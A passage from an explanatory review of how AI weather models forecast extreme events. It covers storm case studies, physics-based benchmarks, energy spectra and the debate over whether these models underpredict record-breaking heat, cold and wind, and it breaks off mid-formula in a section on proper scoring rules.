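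Smoothing is another possible explanation. A model trained to forecast the average blends the possible positions of a storm, which weakens narrow features more than broad ones. For example, suppose the low and its band of strong wind both have bell-shaped cross-sections, with standard deviations of 300 and 50 kilometres, and the storm's position is uncertain by 30 kilometres. Averaging over the possible positions then takes less than 1 per cent off the depth of the low but 14 per cent off the peak of the wind band. These widths are only illustrative, but a model could get Ciarán's pressure right and its wind wrong in this way without having learned any false physics.

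### Storms Amy and Éowyn

If smoothing fully explained the problem, probabilistic training should largely fix it. ECMWF runs two versions of its AI model AIFS that allow a rough test. AIFS Single is trained on squared error, while AIFS ENS is trained on a score for whole sets of forecasts. Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson (2026), in *Severe storms in the age of machine learning*, compared AIFS Single and one member of AIFS ENS with ECMWF's physics-based control forecast for two storms, Éowyn in January 2025 and Amy in October 2025. They used diagnostics similar to those in the Ciarán study, mostly on forecasts made about two days ahead.

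Both versions forecast the tracks, pressure patterns and layout of the fronts well. AIFS Single's forecasts were too smooth, as expected, with weak fronts and weak wind peaks. The AIFS ENS member predicted stronger winds for Amy, peaking at about 27 metres per second, partly because it placed the low more accurately. But both versions underestimated the peak winds of both storms, and the vorticity in their forecasts was too weak.

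Probabilistic training also introduced noise. The AIFS ENS member had more detailed but noisier pressure contours and a disjointed vorticity field. Vorticity depends on differences between winds at neighbouring points, so small irregularities affect it strongly. Karmouche and colleagues warn against reading too much into this one member, since AIFS ENS is meant to be judged by its whole set of forecasts.

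They attribute part of the remaining shortfall to the AIFS grid spacing of about 32 kilometres. That is plausible for the finest features, but in Ciarán the physics-based model behind ERA5 produced strong enough winds at almost the same spacing. Smoothing and resolution probably both contribute, and something else may as well.

Two storms suggest that AIFS may have a problem with land, though they are not enough to establish it. At 54 hours, as Éowyn passed over Ireland, both versions of AIFS weakened the 850-hectopascal winds near the centre over land, while the physics-based forecast and the analysis did not. However, the central pressure in the AIFS forecasts was only about 4 hectopascals too high. AIFS Single also made Amy too shallow at first, partly because of land.

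The true wind peaks are uncertain because Amy knocked out the weather station on the Scottish island of Tiree, another station failed during Éowyn, and the comparison left out stations above 500 metres. In *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), the ECMWF team has begun to look beyond the two storms by measuring the size of departures from geostrophic wind relative to the geostrophic wind itself. So far the team reports systematic differences between AI and physics-based models, especially in the stormy middle latitudes.

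### Storm Poly and a finer grid

A finer grid does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bris, an AI model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, has grid points 2.5 kilometres apart over northern Europe and coarser ones elsewhere. It was trained on 43 years of ERA5 and then on 3.3 years of fine-scale regional analyses. Pasquini and colleagues compared its forecasts of Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023, with those of MEPS, a physics-based model with the same fine grid.

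Bris did well on the usual scores. Six hours ahead, its forecast of the storm's centre was 17 kilometres from the position in the analysis, compared with 14 for MEPS, and its average wind error was lower than MEPS's. But its peak wind was 23.5 metres per second, against 26.1 in MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis. At 30 hours, it underestimated the strong winds south of the centre by at least 10 metres per second.

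Pasquini and colleagues found a more surprising fault when they checked the forecasts for geostrophic balance at places away from the storm's core, where it should roughly hold. The departures from balance were much larger in Bris than in MEPS or the analysis, and they grew with lead time. The cause was fine-scale noise in the forecast fields, and very little noise is enough on such a fine grid. At the latitude of the Netherlands, a one-metre error in the height difference of a pressure surface between points 5 kilometres apart changes the computed geostrophic wind by about 17 metres per second, compared with just over 1 metre per second for points 62 kilometres apart.

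The noise also disrupted the continuity of mass. Where air spreads out horizontally, vertical motion has to change with height to replace it, so maps of the horizontal spreading and of this vertical change should correspond. They did in MEPS and in the analysis, but in Bris they matched only in their broadest features.

Averaging each value over a square about 32 kilometres wide removed the noise and largely restored geostrophic balance. The fault is therefore less serious for someone who only wants a wind map, but the averaging removes much of the reason for using a 2.5-kilometre grid.

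The Bris forecast was too unbalanced at fine scales, but too balanced at larger scales near the storm's core. Pasquini and colleagues tested gradient-wind balance there after fitting a smooth surface to the pressure field to remove noise. Bris departed from balance by at most about 5 metres per second, while MEPS and the analysis departed by up to 15. Some of the real imbalance came from the storm's motion, which strengthened the wind on its southern side and weakened it on the northern side. Bris reproduced this asymmetry too weakly. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that Bris output cannot be used to study how a storm's physical processes unfold, since these depend on the imbalances.

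They do not know what causes the noise, but they suspect the short period of fine-scale training data or the irregular mesh on which the network works. The problem may not be limited to Bris, since Charlton-Perez and colleagues also found unphysical roughness at the smallest scales in all four of their AI models. It also seems to have little to do with Poly. The imbalance was similar at all four times they examined, so they treat it as a general property of the model. A case study can reveal such a fault even when the chosen event did not cause it, but the fault is then little evidence of how the model handles rare storms.

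### One freeze, different verdicts

In February 2021, Arctic air reached Texas, where pipes burst and the power supply failed. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts of wind chill, which combines temperature and wind speed, for the badly affected city of College Station. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had substantially smaller errors than HRES.

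Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora*, examined the same freeze with Aurora, Microsoft's AI weather model. Averaged over their study region, its forecast was 0.24 degrees too warm one day ahead and 4.96 degrees too warm a week ahead. According to the review by Messori and colleagues, Aurora matched GFS, the main US global physics-based model, at one day but was less accurate by day seven. The March 2026 preprint did not include this comparison.

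AI forecasts were better than physics-based ones in one study and worse in the other. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different AI models, physics-based models and measures. The choice of physics-based model may matter most. ECMWF recorded in its notes on the event that HRES forecasts more than three days ahead were over 15 degrees too warm in Texas, so an AI model could beat HRES easily and still be badly wrong. Aurora, with its five-degree error, might have beaten HRES too, although the areas and averaging differ. Pasche and colleagues raise the possibility that damaging events are often ones the operational model forecast poorly, which would make such comparisons unfair to HRES.

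The study also covers the heatwave that hit the Pacific Northwest of North America in June 2021. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES in individual cities. Over the whole region, HRES had smaller errors up to 6.5 days ahead, although the AI models did better in an ordinary summer. Someone who had read only about the freeze would have expected the AI models to do better in the heatwave too.

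Huang and colleagues also tested Aurora on the European cold spell of 2018, and its forecast a week ahead was only 0.96 degrees too warm. The year 2018 was in Aurora's training data and 2021 was not, but the two cold spells also had different causes and covered different regions, so one pair of events can't show whether memorization explains the better result.

Even for one storm and one model, the reported error can change substantially. In the March 2026 preprint of *Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora*, Aurora's average track error for Hurricane Sandy three days ahead was 77 kilometres, but in the June version it was 34. The March version describes its reference as observed storm positions in one place and ERA5 in another, while the June version uses observed positions, which may account for some of the change. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions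 about tropical cyclone intensity can reverse depending on which of these two references researchers use.

*Lightning-Fast Convective Outlooks* (Feldmann, Beucler and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that one event can mislead. It examines an outbreak of 141 tornadoes in the United States in April 2020, and then the whole North American thunderstorm season. Its main measure is CAPE, the energy available to rising air, which depends on temperature and moisture at many heights. FourCastNet-v2 forecast too little CAPE in the outbreak, but over the season it made the air too moist and so forecast far too much. The outbreak occurred in the south-eastern states in spring, while most of the season's storms form over the Great Plains in summer. A developer who corrected the model based on the outbreak would have made it worse for most of the season. The paper concludes that "case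 studies can be misleading for performance evaluation".

### What close examination adds, and where it falls short

The better case studies can reveal flaws that average errors miss and test explanations for them, though Pasche and colleagues call the evidence from case studies anecdotal. Bris would have ranked above MEPS for wind on average error, and only the physical diagnostics revealed the noise. The Ciarán study included a physics-based model with nearly the same grid as the training data, so resolution could largely be ruled out as the explanation for weak winds.

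Case studies also give researchers ideas about why models behave as they do. GraphCast passes information between points at several distances at once, and Charlton-Perez and colleagues suggest that this may be why it formed Ciarán's warm core better. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in this respect. Pasche and colleagues noticed that, in the freeze, the errors of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather depended mostly on the day being forecast, while those of HRES depended more on the day the forecast began. They suggest that the AI models may be unable to reach extreme values even in short-range forecasts, or that the first signs of the freeze were hidden in the starting data and the AI models picked them up better than HRES did. They also say that the way they filled gaps in the HRES data may have contributed to the pattern.

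A successful forecast can also need this kind of scrutiny. Messori and colleagues describe an extreme cold front that crossed the High Plains of the United States in December 2022. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the AI models did not reproduce the front's extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the front speculate that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the models timed this front well because it moved at a typical speed, and they could mistime one that doesn't.

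Much of the evidence still depends on people looking at maps. This is largely how the sharpness of Ciarán's fronts, the disjointed vorticity in Amy and the air flow in Poly were judged. Experienced meteorologists are good at this, but they did not say beforehand how blurred a front could be before they would count it as a failure, and another group might set a different limit. Messori and colleagues cite a study of two other European storms in which AI models matched HRES on the structure of the fronts. It is hard to know whether those models were better, the storms were easier to forecast or the judges were more lenient.

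The events are also few, and researchers picked them after seeing what happened, which can distort the results. Still, forecasts of Ciarán, Amy, Éowyn and Poly, from seven AI models by several developers, placed the low well but made the winds too weak. This is reasonable evidence that AI models share a weakness in forecasting European windstorms, but much weaker evidence about other weather or about models trained differently.

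Ciarán was deeper than any previous November storm over England, yet the AI models forecast its depth. Charlton-Perez and colleagues point out, however, that storms that develop in a similar way under a similar jet stream are common every winter, even in the fairly short ERA5 record. They leave open how AI models would handle a storm with more unusual dynamics, such as a small one that grows rapidly from a wave on an existing front.

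## Physical checks across many events

Researchers usually choose the storms for a case study after seeing what happened, and they often judge the forecasts by eye. They can avoid both problems by selecting events with a fixed rule before looking at any forecast, and computing the same physical diagnostics for each event. Wang and colleagues did this for 820 events in ExtremePhysBench, a benchmark they released in November 2026.

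### How ExtremePhysBench works

The catalogue holds 314 heat events, 106 cold events, 275 periods of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones that reached land, all from 2022 to 2025. Wang and colleagues find heat events by marking every land point where a daily index of heat stress exceeds its local 95th percentile for the time of year. Software then links neighbouring points from day to day, and a linked region counts as an event if it lasts at least three days and covers at least 1,600 grid cells. The median heat event lasted five days and covered 1.8 million square kilometres, about three times the area of France. The rules for cold and rain are similar.

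Each heat, cold or rain event has one target time, midnight UTC at the start of its second day, and every model forecasts it from one to seven days ahead. A cyclone's target time is 24 hours before its last recorded position at sea, with up to 20 forecasts from 6 to 120 hours ahead. The total is 6,317 forecast tasks.

Of the 25 diagnostics, ten apply to every event. These include geostrophic wind, the spin of the air and its resistance to vertical motion. Heat and cold events share five more, such as how fast the wind carries warm or cold air into a region. Another five concern rain and include how much water vapour the air holds and where the winds bring it together. The last five describe a cyclone's structure, including the winds around its centre and the warmth of its core.

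Wang and colleagues compute each diagnostic from the forecast and from ERA5, and call the root-mean-square difference E. They compare with ERA5 instead of with perfect balance because real storms depart from balance. For cyclones they line up the two storm centres first, so that an error in the track doesn't count as an error in structure. The score is

100 · exp(−(E/S)²)

where S is an error scale that they set for each diagnostic. For geostrophic wind 5.5 kilometres up, they take 15 metres per second as a typical wind, divide by √2 to get 10.6 for each of its two components, and set S to half of that, 5.3. A forecast with an error of 3 metres per second then scores 100 · exp(−0.32), or 73. An error of 5.3 scores 37, and an error of 10.6 scores 2.

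The factor of one half is a judgement, and Wang and colleagues say it does not mark the point where a forecast stops being physical. When they halved and doubled all such factors and tried a different weighting, the rankings within each event type stayed the same.

The shape of the formula is a bigger problem for anyone worried about rare failures. The score is practically zero for errors beyond about three times S, so a geostrophic wind that is wrong by 16 metres per second scores about the same as one that is wrong by 60. A few catastrophic forecasts therefore barely affect an average over hundreds of events. If 820 cases contained no failures, the failure rate could be bounded at 0.37 per cent, but that bound does not apply here because no score is defined as a failure.

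### Rankings that change with the process

Wang and colleagues tested six AI models and GFS. Two of the AI models, SFNO and FourCastNet 3, come from Nvidia. The overall score uses only the ten shared diagnostics, while the other columns show three of the event-specific processes.

| | Overall | Rain: amount of water vapour | Cyclones: winds around the centre | Cyclones: warm core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
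| FengWu | 46 | 39 | 70 | 79 |
| Aurora | 43 | 35 | 87 | 83 |
| GraphCast | 42 | 40 | 83 | 86 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42 | 40 | 80 | 83 |
| SFNO | 38 | 32 | 82 | 81 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 36 | 29 | 82 | 78 |
| GFS | 27 | 29 | 63 | 76 |

FengWu has the best overall score and leads on every process in heat events, but it is the worst of the AI models on the winds around a cyclone's centre, where its forecasts get worse especially fast as lead time increases. The overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for hurricane warnings. Other differences are too small to matter much. GraphCast leads on water vapour by less than a point, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for individual processes.

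They also looked for events in which ordinary errors and physical scores disagree. For Tropical Cyclone Meari in August 2022, they compared the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast in 15 fields: two wind components, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces, each at three levels. The two models' errors were within 10 per cent of each other in every field, but Pangu-Weather's physical score was 38.76 and GraphCast's was 29.25. In a heat event in August 2024, Aurora's field errors were 26 per cent larger than FourCastNet 3's, but its physical score was 59, compared with 46 for FourCastNet 3.

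Equal errors can hide such differences because many diagnostics depend on how the wind changes from one point to the next. Suppose two neighbouring points in a cyclone are 25 kilometres apart, and a forecast makes the wind blowing across the line between them 2 metres per second too strong at both. These errors cancel in the spin calculation. If a second forecast makes the wind 2 metres per second too strong at one point and 2 too weak at the other, its squared error is the same, but its spin is wrong by 1.6 times the benchmark's error scale for cyclones. On that diagnostic, the first forecast would score 100 and the second 8.

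Meari shows that this happens in practice, but not how often. Although the catalogue of cyclones was fixed, Wang and colleagues picked this case for its large gap. They had up to 1,875 comparisons to choose from, because six AI models make 15 pairs for each of 125 cyclones. Across all the cyclones, GraphCast scored slightly higher than Pangu-Weather.

### Smooth forecasts and the double penalty

For heat and for rain, the physical scores rank the seven systems in the same order as their average field errors. The rank correlation is 0.89 overall and 0.70 for cyclones. Part of the agreement is probably real, since a model that gets the weather right will also get its structure right. But part may arise because ExtremePhysBench compares diagnostics point by point. A forecast that puts a sharp front in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the front should be and once where it shouldn't,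 and this double penalty favors smooth forecasts.

The double penalty was central to an early critique of AI weather models, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), which compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast Typhoon Doksuri as a shallow low of 986 hectopascals. ECMWF's forecast was 957, and the storm reached 944. Over a few days in September 2023, the vertical motion implied by Pangu-Weather's winds was about 40 per cent weaker than in forecasts from the model behind ERA5. Since rising air produces clouds and rain, a forecaster could not rely on Pangu-Weather to show where the active weather would be.

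Yet between days three and ten, Pangu-Weather had slightly smaller average errors than ECMWF's single forecast. Bonavita suspected that this was partly because Pangu-Weather's forecasts were smoother. Bonavita also reported that the average of all the forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble had clearly smaller errors than both, although averaging smooths forecasts without adding any physics. It remained unclear how much of Pangu-Weather's skill came from smoothness.

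The same effect could distort a physical score. If a forecast again correlates 0.6 with the truth, and a diagnostic normally varies by S, then a forecast with realistic swings has (E/S)² = 0.8 and scores 45. Smoothing the swings to 60 per cent of their real size lowers (E/S)² to 0.64 and raises the score to 53. This eight-point difference is as large as the gap between FengWu and SFNO in the overall ranking.

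GFS and FourCastNet 3 may have come last partly because neither could lower its errors by averaging over possible forecasts. GFS produces a single sharp forecast. FourCastNet 3 is a probabilistic model that can produce many forecasts, but Wang and colleagues ran only one. The published scores do not separate this effect from real faults in the models' physics.

### Energy spectra and GenCast's noise

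An energy spectrum avoids the double penalty because it ignores position. To compute one, researchers split the wind field into waves of every length, from the width of the globe down to the grid spacing, and add up the kinetic energy at each length. In the real atmosphere, halving the wavelength cuts the energy to about an eighth at large scales, and to about a third below several hundred kilometres. Blurring a forecast lowers the energy in the short waves, and random noise raises it.

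Bonavita had reason to doubt, from the forecasts' energy spectra, that Pangu-Weather was simply averaging over possible outcomes. Up to a day ahead, the forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble had hardly diverged and their average was almost as detailed as ERA5, but Pangu-Weather had already lost energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 kilometres. By day five, the ensemble average had lost more energy than Pangu-Weather in the larger weather systems. Pangu-Weather therefore blurred its short forecasts more than the uncertainty required. When such a model makes a storm too weak a day ahead, uncertainty does not fully explain the error.

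Probabilistic models should keep fine detail, but they can fill it with noise. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a team under Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology compared GenCast's forecasts for 2021 with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at the height of the jet stream. GenCast did very well at large scales. Below about 400 kilometres, its energy spectrum levelled off, as it would for white noise, which is random and unrelated from point to point. As lead time grew, energy at the smallest scales fell in the physics-based forecasts but rose in GenCast's.

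The team then split the wind into a part that rotates and a part that spreads out or converges. In the physics-based forecasts the two parts differ in strength over much of this range, but in GenCast they became equal, as they would in random noise. On maps, a grainy texture hid the sharp edges of the jet stream. The team found the same flattening in four versions of GenCast and in ECMWF's AIFS ENS. Given this result, the disjointed vorticity field in one AIFS ENS forecast of Storm Amy seems to reflect a general property of the model, though the case study alone left open the possibility that it was a quirk of that forecast.

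*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also reports that small-scale energy builds up in GenCast and AIFS ENS but falls in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and in the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines neural networks with a solver for the equations of motion. The paper suggests that the buildup comes from random noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. GenCast generates each forecast step from fresh noise of this kind, and AIFS ENS also takes it as an input, while NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 3 use noise that varies smoothly in space. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and a clean test would retrain one of them with only the noise changed.

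*MAUSAM* (2025), which assessed AI models during the South Asian monsoon, found a more favourable result. Of the models it covered, GenCast had the spectrum closest to ERA5's. The findings are compatible, because *MAUSAM* also found some excess energy near the grid scale at the two upper levels it examined. Most of the energy is in the long waves, so a model can match nearly the whole spectrum and still have noise at the short end.

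A good spectrum is also weak evidence of physical behaviour. Randomly shifting the waves in a real wind map relative to each other would preserve the energy at each wavelength, and so the spectrum, but remove any recognisable fronts or storms. Comparing rotating and spreading winds was therefore a useful addition.

### Nine measures over a whole year

Kasteleyn and colleagues combined spectra with other measures in PhysMetrics.Weather, which they released in June 2026. They applied nine measures to ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020. Three track the global totals of dry air, water and energy. Three describe the spectrum, including the wavelength below which a model keeps less than half of ERA5's energy. The other three assess geostrophic balance, hydrostatic balance and how quickly temperature falls with height.

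Dry air can't appear or vanish during a ten-day forecast, but GraphCast lost 0.0031 per cent of it a day, and Pangu-Weather gained 0.0023 per cent. Over ten days, GraphCast's loss would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals, far less than the local drop when a storm passes. The errors in water were larger. Pangu-Weather dried the atmosphere by 0.27 per cent a day relative to ERA5, a faster drift than in HRES or GraphCast.

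By day ten, NeuralGCM did better than the purely AI models on seven of the nine measures, though HRES beat it on four of those seven. Its almost perfect conservation of dry air is weaker evidence than it looks, because the archive had no surface pressure for NeuralGCM. Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead, and the calculated mass of dry air depends almost entirely on surface pressure. NeuralGCM's spectrum is better evidence, since it kept more than half of ERA5's energy down to the limit of its grid for all ten days. But this result depends on the cut-off. At 90 per cent, NeuralGCM falls short at scales below 2,502 kilometres by day ten, and Pangu-Weather only below 1,668. Kasteleyn and colleagues preferred 50 per cent partly because the stricter cut-off made NeuralGCM look worse than its known abilities suggested. That is understandable, but it makes the measure a less independent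 test of NeuralGCM.

Some earlier questions remain open despite more data. Bonavita found that the part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance was too weak in Pangu-Weather, even relative to the balanced part. Kasteleyn and colleagues found departures slightly larger than in ERA5, by 1 to 2 metres per second. Bonavita used three days of data and Kasteleyn and colleagues used a year, but their methods also differed. Kasteleyn and colleagues included latitudes closer to the equator, where small errors in pressure produce large errors in the calculated wind, and they squared the departures, which gives more weight to large ones.

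The physical measures provide information that ordinary errors lack. In PhysMetrics.Weather, the rank correlation between a physical measure and the forecast error across Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts was mostly below 0.3 and never reached 0.5. In ExtremePhysBench, the typical correlation across events for a single model was between 0.53 and 0.87. The correlations in PhysMetrics.Weather are probably lower largely because most of its measures do not depend on where a feature is.

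Kasteleyn and colleagues warn that a high score "does not guarantee absolute physical consistency" and could create a false sense of security. The archive lacked rainfall or vertical motion data for some models, so they could not check the full water cycle. Global totals can also hide local faults, because the total stays correct if a model adds water to one storm and removes the same amount from another.

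### Recent weather and an imperfect reference

Selecting events by fixed rules removes the suspicion that researchers chose them to suit a conclusion, and a large catalogue includes kinds of weather that no case study has covered. All the events in ExtremePhysBench happened after the period covered by the models' training data, so memorisation cannot explain a good score.

But most of these events are not very extreme. By definition, about 18 days a year exceed a local 95th percentile. The size and duration rules make the events rarer than that, but do not require them to break records. The target time is fixed at midnight UTC, which is the middle of the night in Europe and late afternoon in California, so the forecasts do not always cover the hottest part of a heatwave. There are three times as many heat events as cold ones, probably in part because the thresholds come from 1991–2020 and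 the world has warmed since. Even so, the weather of 2022 to 2025 is close to that of the training period, and good average results on these events are little evidence of how a model would perform in an unprecedented one.

The choice of reference also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues judged the same GFS forecasts against GFS's own analyses instead of ERA5, the overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3 and the cyclone score from 41.7 to 50.2. The overall score was still below those of the AI models, but those models were both started from ERA5 and judged against it. According to Bonavita, starting from ERA5 instead of ECMWF's operational analysis adds about six hours of forecast skill, because ERA5 uses later observations. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM beat HRES on the fall of temperature with height when the reference was ERA5, but lost to it when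 the reference was ECMWF's operational analysis.

ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, and matching it is not the same as obeying physical law. For example, the hydrostatic diagnostic in ExtremePhysBench measures how far a layer's thickness departs from the value its temperature implies, and gives higher scores to forecasts whose departure matches ERA5's. Most of the departure in ERA5 is a by-product of data processing. Where ERA5 departs by a thousandth of the layer's thickness, about 1.5 metres for the lowest layer tested, a forecast in perfect hydrostatic balance would score only 37. ERA5's grid is also too coarse to capture the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a forecast with realistic winds could score lower than one whose winds are too weak.

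Finally, all 25 diagnostics describe the atmosphere at a single moment. They do not test whether the forecast reached that state through the right processes, or whether it will develop correctly from there. Lassen and colleagues came closer to testing this by checking whether winter conditions in the stratosphere led to the same later circulation in AI forecasts as in ERA5. Of the three models they tested, FengWu, the overall leader in ExtremePhysBench, had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time. It also reproduced the later circulation best for the first three days, but by day ten it did so worst.

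## Statistical tests on record-breaking weather

The events in ExtremePhysBench were unusual for their place and season, but they did not have to break records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts only on records. They looked at single variables instead of physical relations, which allowed them to collect about 250,000 cases from one year. They found that AI models did worse than HRES on these records and concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion.

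### HRES against three AI models

Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell separately at midnight and at noon UTC. Because the limits are monthly, an unusually mild January night can be a heat record.

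The study compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

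The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, mainly because the models underestimated how extreme the weather would be by more as that margin grew. HRES's errors grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. The AI models forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as its own reference data contained.

Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the local training data, which they called a "structural extrapolation problem". The equations in a physics-based model have no such limit. In conference slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem with several neural networks that fit the same points almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behave arbitrarily outside that range. They expected probabilistic AI models to have a similar problem because they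 learn from the same historical data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting cases by their outcome can make a good forecast look bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict a catastrophe every time, because nobody counts the false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecast only on such days, it will seem too low even if it is well calibrated.

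Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist one. Over the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

The same effect can produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose

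outcome = forecast + noise

where the noise is independent of the forecast and nobody can predict it. The outcome has a variance of 1, of which the noise contributes 0.2. This forecast is ideal, since outcomes average 2 whenever it is 2, and 3 whenever it is 3. But when an outcome is very high, the noise has usually helped to push it up. If all these quantities are normally distributed with mean zero, the forecast that preceded an outcome y was on average only 0.8y, which leaves a shortfall of 0.2y.

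| Cases selected | Average outcome | Average shortfall of the ideal forecast | Forecasts above the threshold, relative to outcomes above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome above 2 | 2.37 | 0.47 | 56% |
| Outcome above 3 | 3.28 | 0.66 | 29% |
| Outcome above 4 | 4.23 | 0.85 | 12% |

The ideal forecast underpredicts extreme outcomes, the shortfall grows almost linearly with the threshold, and the forecast crosses the threshold too rarely. Zhang and colleagues attributed these three symptoms to a failure of extrapolation, but the ideal forecast has no cap or other flaw. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that growing underprediction is not in itself evidence of a cap.

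However, this argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of the equations, so it resembles the ideal forecast plus random noise. Such a forecast crosses each threshold as often as the outcome does. But its noise is unrelated to the noise in the outcome, so on extreme days it still falls short by the same 0.47 or 0.66 on average, and its errors vary more. Selecting by outcome should therefore hurt a perfect single run at least as much as a perfect average, so HRES's smaller errors must have another cause. HRES may have had better information about these events, it may forecast extremes too often, or its reference data may have favoured it.

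A real cap on forecasts would show up if researchers grouped cases by forecast instead of by outcome. If a model could never forecast more than 2, it would also forecast 2 on days when 3 was the best estimate, so the outcomes after a forecast of 2 would average well above 2. The local record, at least, is not a hard cap for GraphCast. Van Velthoven and colleagues, using a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues, counted 3,888 heat records in its two-day forecasts for 2020. About 74 per cent of these records also occurred in ERA5.

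Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to guard against the dilemma. First, they compared hits with false alarms while shifting each model's forecasts up and down, which should remove the effect of a constant shortfall. Second, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better in both checks. These are reasonable precautions, but they do not remove the influence of the reference data.

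### Temperature rankings depend on the reference data

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against its own starting analyses, known as HRES-fc0. This common practice avoids penalising a model for systematic differences between the two datasets, but it means that the AI models and HRES were scored against different versions of the weather.

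Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, using the same reference for every model. Their study is not an exact replication because they used a 1.5-degree grid. The table shows root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind. All the columns cover records identified in ERA5 and differ only in the data used to measure the errors.

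| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Cold, against ERA5 | Cold, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For temperature records, HRES has the largest error of the four models when measured against ERA5 and the smallest against HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues' setup corresponds to comparing HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42. Much of the difference between HRES's two errors is unrelated to records, since its temperature error over all days is also higher against ERA5 (1.60 degrees) than against HRES-fc0 (0.96 degrees). For wind records, HRES has the smallest error against either reference.

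The choice of reference also affects the F1 score, which combines hits and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. When Van Velthoven and colleagues defined heat records by ERA5, HRES scored 0.29 and GraphCast 0.47. When they used HRES-fc0 instead, HRES scored 0.53 and GraphCast 0.40. If each model is paired with its own reference, HRES scores higher, 0.53 to 0.47. The ranking also reversed in cases where both models forecast a heat record, with GraphCast closer to ERA5 and HRES closer to HRES-fc0.

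Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 for all of them, and HRES still did better. That agrees with the HRES-fc0 columns of the table. But the operational GraphCast's result is weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which included the records of 2020. It showed the same growing shortfall even though it had trained on those events. Unfamiliarity therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, but smoothing can, because training on squared error causes smoothing in both familiar and unfamiliar weather.

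### Scores that count the false alarms

To focus on extremes without rewarding exaggeration, a score has to include the days on which nothing extreme happened. It should also be proper, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event such as a new record, the usual choice is the Brier score,

BS = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 30 per cent, a forecaster who says 30 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.57. If only the days with a record counted, saying 100 per cent every time would be the best strategy.

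The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a forecast of a quantity such as temperature. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

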